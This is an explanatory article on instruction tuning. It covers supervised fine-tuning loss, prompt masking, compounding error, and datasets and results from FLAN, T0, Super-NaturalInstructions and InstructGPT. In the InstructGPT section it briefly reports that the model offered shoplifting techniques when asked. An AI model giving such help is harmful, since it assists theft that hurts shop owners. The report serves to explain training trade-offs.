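# Instruction tuning with human-written demonstrations

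## What a demonstration is and how a model learns from it

Instruction tuning trains a language model to do what a written request asks. The model learns from demonstrations, each of which is a prompt paired with an answer that shows the wanted behaviour. In the original form of the method, a person writes the answer. Training starts from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Everything developers do after that to shape how the model behaves in use is called post-training, and instruction tuning is normally the first part of it.

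### Why a base model needs demonstrations

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a base model built by OpenAI. The prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts in French, none of them about a frog. One was about a child curious about the games of the gods. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using demonstrations and further training, wrote the requested story.

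GPT-3's output is a plausible continuation of a web page, since a page that opens with one writing exercise may well contain several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a shorter example of the same failure, in which a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

The frog example is only an illustration. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to make the point, though they did not hand-pick the outputs, and they report that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. The InstructGPT model in the example had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so its answer cannot be attributed to demonstrations alone. GPT-3 could do tasks of this kind with more careful prompting, which suggests that it already had much of the ability and mainly lacked the tendency to answer.

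Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given answers token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on many different instructions and answers, intended to teach the model to follow instructions it has not seen. Training a model only on summaries of legal judgments would therefore be SFT but not instruction tuning. Practitioners often ignore the difference, and Lambert uses both names for the same stage.

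### The demonstration as a sequence of tokens

A model takes in a demonstration as one sequence of tokens, so the sequence must mark who is speaking. Code called the chat template adds these markers. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "Paris." In a format that Lambert describes, which derives from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, the sequence begins with a start-of-message marker, the role name "user", a line break, the question and a closing marker. The answer follows in the same format, with the role name "assistant", and its closing marker serves as the end-of-turn token. A system message with standing instructions, such as the date or a persona to adopt, can come before both messages.

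The end-of-turn token counts as part of the answer, so training on it teaches the model to stop. When the model is in use, the software puts the user's question into the same template, adds the opening of an assistant turn, and lets the model generate until it produces the end-of-turn token. Lambert's companion code trains a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on No Robots, a collection of roughly 10,000 human-written demonstrations. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops.

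### The loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns each answer token a probability given the prompt and the answer so far. The SFT loss on one demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this sum, which makes the annotator's tokens more probable. Many implementations divide the sum by $T$, which gives the mean loss per token. At every position, the model receives the annotator's preceding tokens, even if it would have written something different.

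Take the three-token answer "Paris", full stop, end-of-turn, with invented probabilities from early and late in training (logarithms are natural).

| Answer token | Early probability | Early loss | Late probability | Late loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| full stop | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| end-of-turn | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 0.84 | | 0.17 |

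The full stop accounts for nearly two thirds of the early loss, because the negative logarithm rises steeply as a probability falls. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that the model writes exactly this answer when sampling freely, which increases from 8% early on to 60% later.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the averaged version of the loss gives every target token in an answer the same weight, whether it matters or is filler. The loss also rewards the annotator's exact wording. If the annotator wrote "Paris.", any probability the model puts on "It is Paris." raises the loss, although a user would be happy with either.

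Ouyang and colleagues found this gap between matching the text and answering well when they trained GPT-3 on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The model was already overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations. Further passes still improved both human ratings of its answers and the scores from a model trained to predict such ratings, so the loss, though useful for training, is a poor guide to when to stop.

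### Why the prompt usually does not count

The sum above includes only answer tokens. The model still conditions on the prompt, but the training code sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, which practitioners call masking. According to Lambert, the loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining.

The usual argument for masking the prompt is that an assistant needs to write answers, not predict what users will type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic-English model, gives the reason that masking "ensures that short responses are not penalized". Without masking, a one-word answer to a page-long question would be a tiny part of the training example.

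Masking also reduces the computation needed to train on long conversations. Training on each reply separately would mean running the model once per reply, with a longer history each time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a procedure that gets the same total loss by running the model once on the whole conversation, zeroing the loss terms for the user's messages and keeping those for the replies. Some developers mask the earlier replies too and score only the last one.

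Full masking is popular, but it is not certain to give the best model. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including instruction tokens in the loss and leaving out only the template's fixed tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) varies the weights on the prompt and the answer across five models, three training sets and five benchmarks. The best results came from a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the answer, and the standard loss was often worse. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and from 31.8 to 29.7 with English and French left out. That result is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from a single pair of runs on 30,000 synthetic examples, with a model that had already been through instruction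 tuning. The five-model comparison is stronger evidence. Masking seems to be a reasonable convention that some projects could improve on.

### Imitation and compounding error

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which researchers used for self-driving cars and other machines long before chatbots. They record the action an expert takes in each situation and train a model to predict the action from the situation. In SFT, the expert is the annotator, the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token.

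The method's weakness is that the model trains only on partial answers written by the annotator, but in use it continues from its own text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines this mismatch as exposure bias: once the output departs from the reference, later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because a competent annotator seldom writes half a bad answer and then corrects it.

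Longer answers are more likely to stray from familiar ground. If each token had an independent 1% chance of straying, a 50-token answer would stay on familiar ground throughout 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$), and a 200-token answer only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$). Real errors are not independent, and an answer can stray without being ruined.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

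$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Intuitively, the square arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the learner can do up to 4 units worse than the expert on a 200-step task and up to 16 units worse on a 400-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.02 and 0.04.

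This is a worst case, but errors do compound in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem for which Kääriäinen derived the exact expected number of mistakes. With a 1% error rate and 200 steps, the formula gives about 76 mistakes, compared with 2 if errors were isolated. The harm depends largely on whether a mistake can be repaired. A wrong figure early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong, whereas a clumsy phrase early in an essay does little harm to the rest.

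In DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those pairs added to the training set. If the learner's mistakes are recoverable, the extra error then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. For a language model, the equivalent is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. Demonstrations written by people are off-policy. Applying DAgger literally would require annotators to correct a model's half-finished answers token by token, which seems impractical at any scale.

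Researchers disagree about how much compounding error hurts SFT. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) re-examined behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. They compared whole sequences instead of counting disagreements step by step, as the older analysis does. They proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with sequence length. Their result assumes that the total reward for a sequence stays within a fixed range (for example, one mark for a correct solution of any length) and that the model can represent the expert's behaviour, within a family of candidate behaviours that is not too large for the data. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory. Small tests on language generation mostly did too, though Foster and his colleagues call those results more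 nuanced.

People who write demonstrations make mistakes, however. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these by giving each recorded action a probability $\eta$ of coming from noise instead of from the true expert. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly one divided by the demonstration's length, an average of about one error per demonstration, a learner that has only the recordings needs exponentially more of them as length grows to do as well as the expert would without the noise. A learner that can consult the same noisy expert about its own attempts needs only polynomially more. The paper mentions typos and inconsistencies in human text as one source of such noise, but its experiments used artificial experts on modular addition and school mathematics. The result plausibly extends to human demonstrations, where a stray error would matter little in a short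 reply but could matter a good deal in a long chain of reasoning, though this is untested.

### The usual order of post-training

SFT normally comes first because the later steps need a model that already answers prompts. In the second step, annotators compare two or more answers to a prompt and judge which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard version, a one-point lead over another answer corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model. Using human judgements this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data in the third step are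 on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own output. SFT takes little computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. By 2026, Lambert writes, recipes varied widely among developers, and many had added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but models trained with RLHF still began with instruction tuning.

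## Instructions added to existing datasets in Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0

Instruction tuning began in 2020 and 2021, when natural language processing (NLP) researchers wanted to test whether a model could do a kind of task it had never trained on, given only a written description. They already had hundreds of datasets, each containing human-labelled examples of one narrow task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. These datasets lacked instructions that a model could read, so several groups added them and kept the existing labels as the answers. The new human writing in these early demonstrations is therefore in the prompt.

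### Base models given instructions without training

In 2020, people usually got a base model to do a new task by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) instead gave the model instructions that dataset builders had written for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The model was GPT-2, an OpenAI base model with 1.5 billion parameters. One task was to write questions about the highlights of a news story.

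The evaluation was lenient, since annotators ignored irrelevant text after a valid answer and the experimenters reported the better of two sampling methods for each task. GPT-2 still followed the instructions in only 4.2% of its attempts at the news task, 0.4% at writing three sentences about a photo caption, and 0.2% at writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. On the much simpler task of writing the *n*th word of a sentence, it was right 2% of the time.

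Many of the errors were like GPT-3's reply to the frog prompt. In 24% of the news outputs, GPT-2 added to the highlights instead of asking about them, and in 19% of the caption outputs it wrote more instructions. GPT-2 was small even then, and Efrat and Levy had no access to GPT-3, so their result is weak evidence about larger base models. It does show that a model could write fluent English and still be nearly useless at following instructions.

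### Guidelines written for crowdworkers

Crowdworker guidelines also became the first large set of training instructions. For *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues asked the builders of existing datasets for their guidelines and raw data. Building one dataset could involve writing a question, answering it and then inventing wrong answers, so they split each set of guidelines into separate tasks. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples.

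The instructions are long because the dataset creators wrote them to keep crowdworkers from making mistakes. In one task, the worker reads a sentence and writes a question about how long an event lasted. The guidelines define "event duration" and give a good example, which uses a sentence about Jack playing basketball after school to ask how long he played. They also give a bad example, which asks how long someone did his homework when the sentence already says two hours. Mishra and colleagues edited this material, filled gaps, and sorted it into fixed fields, including a definition, things to avoid, and positive and negative examples with reasons. Each task took them about 5 to 34 hours, which implies about 300 to 2,100 hours for the whole set. The time varied mostly because of the work of extracting the crowdworkers' original inputs and outputs from the raw files.

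They then fine-tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between an output and a reference answer from 0 to 100. BART scored 32 when trained and tested with the full instructions, and 13 with only the inputs. Training on more tasks raised the score on unseen tasks when BART was given instructions, but made no real difference without them.

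The 13 is a weak baseline, because a model that sees only an input has to guess the task. On classification tasks, it scored 0. Adding a one-sentence prompt raised that score to 7, and adding the definition as well raised it to 50, presumably because the definition specifies which labels are allowed. BART also beat GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger and scored 24, but only when the instructions included negative examples. Without them, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35. Models trained separately on each test task averaged 66, so even the better results were far below what BART could learn with direct training.

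### Turning a labelled example into a demonstration

Most NLP datasets have no detailed guidelines to recover. The alternative is to write a template, a short instruction with gaps for the fields of a dataset. Two projects did this at scale within weeks of each other. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, a model built at Google. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, built by a large group of researchers coordinated by the BigScience project.

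The conversion is easiest to follow with natural language inference, a standard research task. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One example in the FLAN data comes from CommitmentBank, a dataset with 250 training examples.

1. The original record has three fields. The premise is a conversation in which a woman describes riding an exercise bike and ends, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it". The label is *contradiction*.
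2. A researcher writes a template. This one places the premise first, then asks, "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", followed by the hypothesis and a question mark.
3. The researcher also decides how to put each label into words. Entailment becomes "Yes", contradiction becomes "No", and the third label becomes "It's impossible to say". In FLAN, the prompt ends with these options, so that the model knows which answers are acceptable.
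4. Code fills in the gaps. The finished prompt contains the conversation, the question and the list of options, and the answer is "No".

The same code converts every other record in the dataset. A different template gives a different demonstration from the same record. In one T0 template, the question is whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, and the possible answers are "yes", "maybe" and "no". Some templates reverse the task. For a film review labelled positive, the instruction can be to write a positive review, and the review becomes the answer.

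In the CommitmentBank example, the answer is a single word that records a judgement made years earlier for another purpose. With the prompt masked, the loss is computed only on that word and the end-of-turn token. A model can learn from such an example to read a question and choose among the permitted replies, but it learns almost nothing about how to explain something or how much to say.

### Holding out whole kinds of task

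Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a collection of datasets described by instructions. They called this "instruction tuning", and others adopted the name. They started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, and used 62 public datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, up to three of which reversed the task. Training took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

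To test FLAN on unseen types of task, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering (answering without a passage to consult). For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model on data that left out the whole cluster, so FLAN is a family of models. Leaving out only one dataset would not have been enough, because a model that trains on five entailment datasets and does well on a sixth may simply have learned entailment. When they tested entailment, they also left out paraphrase detection, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other.

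They mainly compared FLAN with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Both models were tested zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples. FLAN did better on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, however, they used whichever template did best on labelled validation examples, which a strictly zero-shot model would not have. The table covers four of the datasets and gives FLAN's average over templates instead. Translation scores are BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

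| Task (dataset) | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| French to English (WMT'14) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Completing a sentence with the right person (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

The comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative, because FLAN is the same model with instruction tuning added. It is still not quite fair, because LaMDA-PT received prompts that other researchers had optimized for GPT-3. LaMDA-PT could not follow FLAN's own prompts. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

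With five solved examples in its prompt, LaMDA-PT scored 34.7 on French to English translation, close to the 35.5 FLAN scored with none. This suggests that the base model could already translate, and that instruction tuning let it do so from an instruction alone. Instruction tuning added little when the task was to finish a sentence, which is what a base model does anyway. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such commonsense and coreference tasks.

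T0 is much smaller, with 11 billion parameters, and is based on a version of Google's T5 model. Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task: entailment, coreference (working out which person or thing a word refers to), sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They chose entailment partly because most people can do it without being taught. T0 improved on its base model on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of them. For each dataset, Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all the prompts and did not use validation scores to select prompts. GPT-3's published figures came from one prompt per dataset, so the comparison is rough, but T0's results do not depend on choosing a prompt that favoured it.

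### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or vary one part of a method. In the first, they held out entailment, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning, and trained on between one and seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each cluster they added except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing, and it had not levelled off at seven clusters. Using up to four datasets from each cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10% on average.

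The second ablation tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks would have been enough. One model was trained on bare inputs and answers, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, the model with bare inputs 37.3, and the model with dataset names about 47. The model with bare inputs may have scored lower than FLAN partly because the test prompts contained instructions and its training examples did not. This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the model with dataset names scored no better than 47 even when the test used dataset names too.

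This is good evidence that written instructions help, though it does not show why. The leading hypothesis at the time was that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but other experiments had cast doubt on how much the meaning of a prompt matters. Sanh and colleagues deliberately took no position on this, claiming only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that such training generalizes.

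Wei and colleagues repeated FLAN's training with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Surprisingly, instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for the two largest models but worsened it for the other three. They suggested that a small model may use up its capacity learning the training tasks, leaving little for new ones. T0 gained on every held-out dataset with only 11 billion parameters, which counts against a general rule. The BART result is weaker counterevidence because it was a comparison with a model fine-tuned without instructions, not with the base model. FLAN and T0 differ in architecture, pretraining, tasks and prompts, so comparing the two papers cannot establish which difference matters. The safest conclusion is that 8 billion parameters was too few for FLAN's training setup.

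The projects' results also differ on how much it helps to write more prompts for each dataset. In FLAN, going from one template per dataset to ten had a very small effect, which vanished when there were more datasets per cluster. Sanh and colleagues found that more prompts per dataset consistently raised T0's median score and made the model less sensitive to phrasing. Their measure was partly different from FLAN's because it included the spread across wordings as well as typical performance. Both sets of results favour spending limited writing time on covering more tasks, but extra wordings seem worthwhile if users will phrase the same request in many ways.

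### Scaling up with outside contributors

The FLAN team, about nine people, wrote its templates themselves. T0 needed more variety, so its organizers put out an open call to researchers, and 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. They wrote and shared templates in PromptSource, which Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) describe as a development environment for prompts. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand the prompt. The organizers also encouraged contributors to be creative, because nobody knew what made a prompt effective.

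*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these efforts, returned to full task definitions and expanded the original 61 tasks to 1,616, covering 76 task types and 55 languages. The 88 contributors were NLP practitioners and students, some of whom took part as a class project. They submitted tasks through GitHub. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions.

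| Collection | Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Builders of the original datasets, with later editing | 61 | 134.4 |
| FLAN | The project's researchers | 620 | 8.2 |
| PromptSource (T0) | 36 contributors | 2,073 | 24.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 88 contributors | 1,616 | 56.6 |

Based on the lengths that Wang and colleagues give, FLAN's templates total roughly 5,000 words. The datasets behind them took years of paid annotation, which the instruction writers could reuse for free. Because the method relied on existing datasets, a small amount of new writing could produce a large amount of training data, but the method could not easily extend to tasks for which no dataset existed.

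Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. They held out whole categories of tasks and removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Tk-Instruct beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points, and human judges rated its outputs at least as good as the reference answer in 77% of cases. Its lead over InstructGPT is real on this test, but Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in the same format as the test tasks, with a definition followed by two examples. ROUGE-L also rewards matching the reference wording, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the expected label alone. Later researchers used the same test tasks to evaluate training data written by models.

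*The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the most popular public instruction collections, added new templates and trained models on a mix of prompt settings. These models outperformed those trained on earlier collections, including Super-NaturalInstructions, on tasks similar to those in training and on two held-out benchmarks. This fits the ablations, in which adding more kinds of task kept improving performance.

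### Research tasks and users' requests

Across these projects, training on many tasks with written instructions improved models' performance on kinds of task they had not seen. This held for different model architectures and for instructions from different writers. The FLAN paper checked whether test examples had leaked into the pretraining data and found no sign that leakage had substantially inflated the scores.

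The unseen tasks, though, came from the same kinds of datasets as the training tasks. Researchers had designed nearly all of them to isolate one skill and to allow automatic scoring, and the test procedures narrowed the range further. Mishra and colleagues excluded tasks from the test set if they had no reasonably reliable automatic metric. T0 excluded programming languages and subjects that need specialist knowledge. Its main tests scored the model on which of the listed options it found most probable, so the model did not have to write an answer. FLAN trained on answers of at most 256 tokens and left summarization out of the evaluation because most of the documents were too long for the model's input.

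People using an assistant are more likely to ask it to draft a letter or explain an error than to ask whether one sentence entails another. The first kind of request has many good answers, and their quality depends on tone, completeness and judgement. Accuracy on a labelled dataset measures none of these. Wei and colleagues printed some open-ended outputs, including a story about carrots, but they chose the story from 16 attempts by its probability under the model and did not systematically evaluate such writing. They also reported that FLAN answered incorrectly when asked for the second word of a sentence, a simple request that GPT-2 had also failed a year earlier. When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question instead.

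The benchmark scores did not measure how a model trained on these datasets would handle requests that people had written for their own purposes. OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and testing it on prompts from OpenAI customers.

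## InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI built InstructGPT by paying about 40 people to write and judge answers to requests like those its customers made. The model trained on the written answers was the first from OpenAI that customers could simply instruct, and OpenAI later reused the answers to help train ChatGPT.

### Earlier uses of written answers

OpenAI had already trained language models on written answers for narrower purposes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, then used preference comparisons to improve the models. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote a small set of answers to questions on sensitive subjects and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which brought its answers closer to the values they had chosen. For *WebGPT* (2021), people answered questions using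 a text-only web browser, and their searches, clicks and quotations served as the demonstrations.

Each of these projects dealt with one task or one aspect of behaviour, but an annotator working on InstructGPT might have to write rap lyrics, list the place names in a news article or draft a reply to an email.

### Choosing and instructing the annotators

Ouyang and colleagues hired the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Some prompts would touch on controversial subjects, so they wanted people who noticed sensitive content and handled it well. They compared applicants on four criteria:

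1. The applicant flagged which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings. The researchers had flagged the same items and measured the agreement.
2. The applicant ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. The applicant wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
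4. The applicant said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally select people by demographic group, and this question was meant to help it assemble a team that covered many of them.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average grade of 6 on the third. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

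The first two criteria favoured applicants who agreed with OpenAI's researchers, and the same researchers graded the third, a writing test. That test covered only sensitive prompts, but annotators marked just 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive. The screening did not test whether applicants could explain a concept clearly or get the facts right on an ordinary subject.

The researchers wrote instructions for each task, revised them during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to allow this close contact. Annotators had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

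Annotators ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed these priorities for the final evaluations. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered several techniques, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the training priority on helpfulness. They were considering demonstrations of refusal, but expected that a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests and that different applications would need different limits.

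### How the first model drew its own prompts

OpenAI wanted demonstrations for real requests, but it had few requests to work from. Customers using GPT-3 wrote text for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that broke off after the second name. They seldom typed a plain instruction. The annotators therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, in three kinds:

- For plain prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied.
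- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction along with several queries and their answers.
- For user-based prompts, they worked from the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which customers use its models. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate annotator first turned the applications into vague, general tasks.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the annotators' answers to these prompts. It deployed this first model as a beta version in January 2021, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers began writing instructions once they had a model that accepted them.

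OpenAI collected these prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where it notified users that their prompts could be used for training. It left out data from customers' finished products. It also removed near-duplicates, kept no more than about 200 prompts per customer and deleted personal information from the training set. None of the training prompts came from customers whose prompts appeared in the test set.

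Most of these prompts went into the later steps. Customers wrote all 31,144 training prompts for reinforcement learning and about 80% of those for the reward model. The early demonstrations taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the resulting model attracted the requests that OpenAI needed for RLHF.

### Inside the dataset

The SFT dataset depends much less on customers. Lengths in this table are in tokens and cover the training and validation prompts together.

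| Who wrote the prompt | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Mean prompt length | Mean answer length | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 11,295 | 1,550 | 437 | 38 | 18 |
| Customers | 1,430 | 103 | 153 | 88 | 39 |

Annotators wrote all the answers and 89% of the training prompts. In its announcement, OpenAI described the demonstrations as answers to prompts from customers, but only the other 11% were.

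The count of 11,295 also overstates how many separate tasks the annotators thought of. Suppose an annotator wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with five tweets, each labelled positive or negative. Code could turn these into five training examples, each with four labelled tweets in the prompt and the remaining tweet's label as the answer. OpenAI made many of its training examples this way, sampling different sets of solved examples for the same instruction. This helps explain why the annotators' prompts are so long and the answers so short.

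Multiplying the counts by the mean lengths gives about 620,000 tokens of answers, or perhaps 470,000 words, the length of a few long novels. Half of the answers to annotators' prompts are 18 tokens or shorter, enough for a label, a phrase or a short sentence. A good part of the dataset is therefore closer in length to FLAN's converted benchmarks than to the long replies people now expect from a chatbot.

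Ouyang and colleagues print five demonstrations, which they picked from 15 to show a range of tasks. One prompt contains a definition of "serendipity" and a request for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with more definitions and requests, while the annotator wrote a sentence about meeting someone by chance.

Two of the five have flaws. One asked the annotator for a positive and a negative trend from a news report about unemployment. In the report, weekly jobless claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the annotator gave the first figure as 860,000. The other prompt asks for an "ELI5" ("explain like I'm five") answer about the lump people feel in their chest under stress, but the annotator's reply refers to the glottis, the vagus nerve and cortisol. Five examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but SFT trains a model to reproduce such mistakes along with everything else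 in the demonstrations.

### What demonstrations achieved and what RLHF added

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes despite the early overfitting, and chose the final version by its reward model score. Preference data had therefore already influenced the SFT model they used for comparison.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 0.13% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and reinforcement learning, which used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), took about 1.6%. OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the PPO-ptx version, which also trained on some of GPT-3's pretraining text to limit the loss of other abilities.

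Annotators then compared how the models answered prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a carefully written few-shot prompt, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with PPO did best. The results people usually quote are for the PPO models. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

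InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time. If the demonstrations accounted for all of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, this figure would be about 50%, and if they accounted for none of it, about 85%. Demonstrations clearly helped, but RLHF probably added more. The SFT model also seems only modestly better than a well-prompted GPT-3, since InstructGPT beat both by nearly the same margin. According to Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, said in a talk that his team still used supervised learning but that it was "just not the main one" of their tools.

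RLHF depended on the demonstrations. Most of the answers that annotators compared came from SFT models, and reinforcement learning began from a separate SFT model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers tried several variants of this starting model and found that the choice made little difference, but every variant they describe was trained on the demonstrations.

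The table gives more detail about what each step changed, using automatic tests of the 175-billion-parameter models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and DROP and SQuAD test reading comprehension. TruthfulQA figures are percentages of answers, and the other scores measure overlap with a reference answer or translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
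| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| DROP, no solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, solved examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD, no solved examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French to English, no solved examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

On TruthfulQA, the SFT model gave true answers nearly twice as often as GPT-3, but almost half of those answers were uninformative. The share that was both true and informative hardly rose. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model to avoid false statements mainly by saying less. The large gains came with RLHF, but the automatic grading exaggerates them. Human graders found a significant but small improvement.

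Similarly, when the models continued passages likely to lead to offensive text, the SFT model was the least toxic, but annotators also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short or degenerate text. Training on so many brief answers could have contributed to this.

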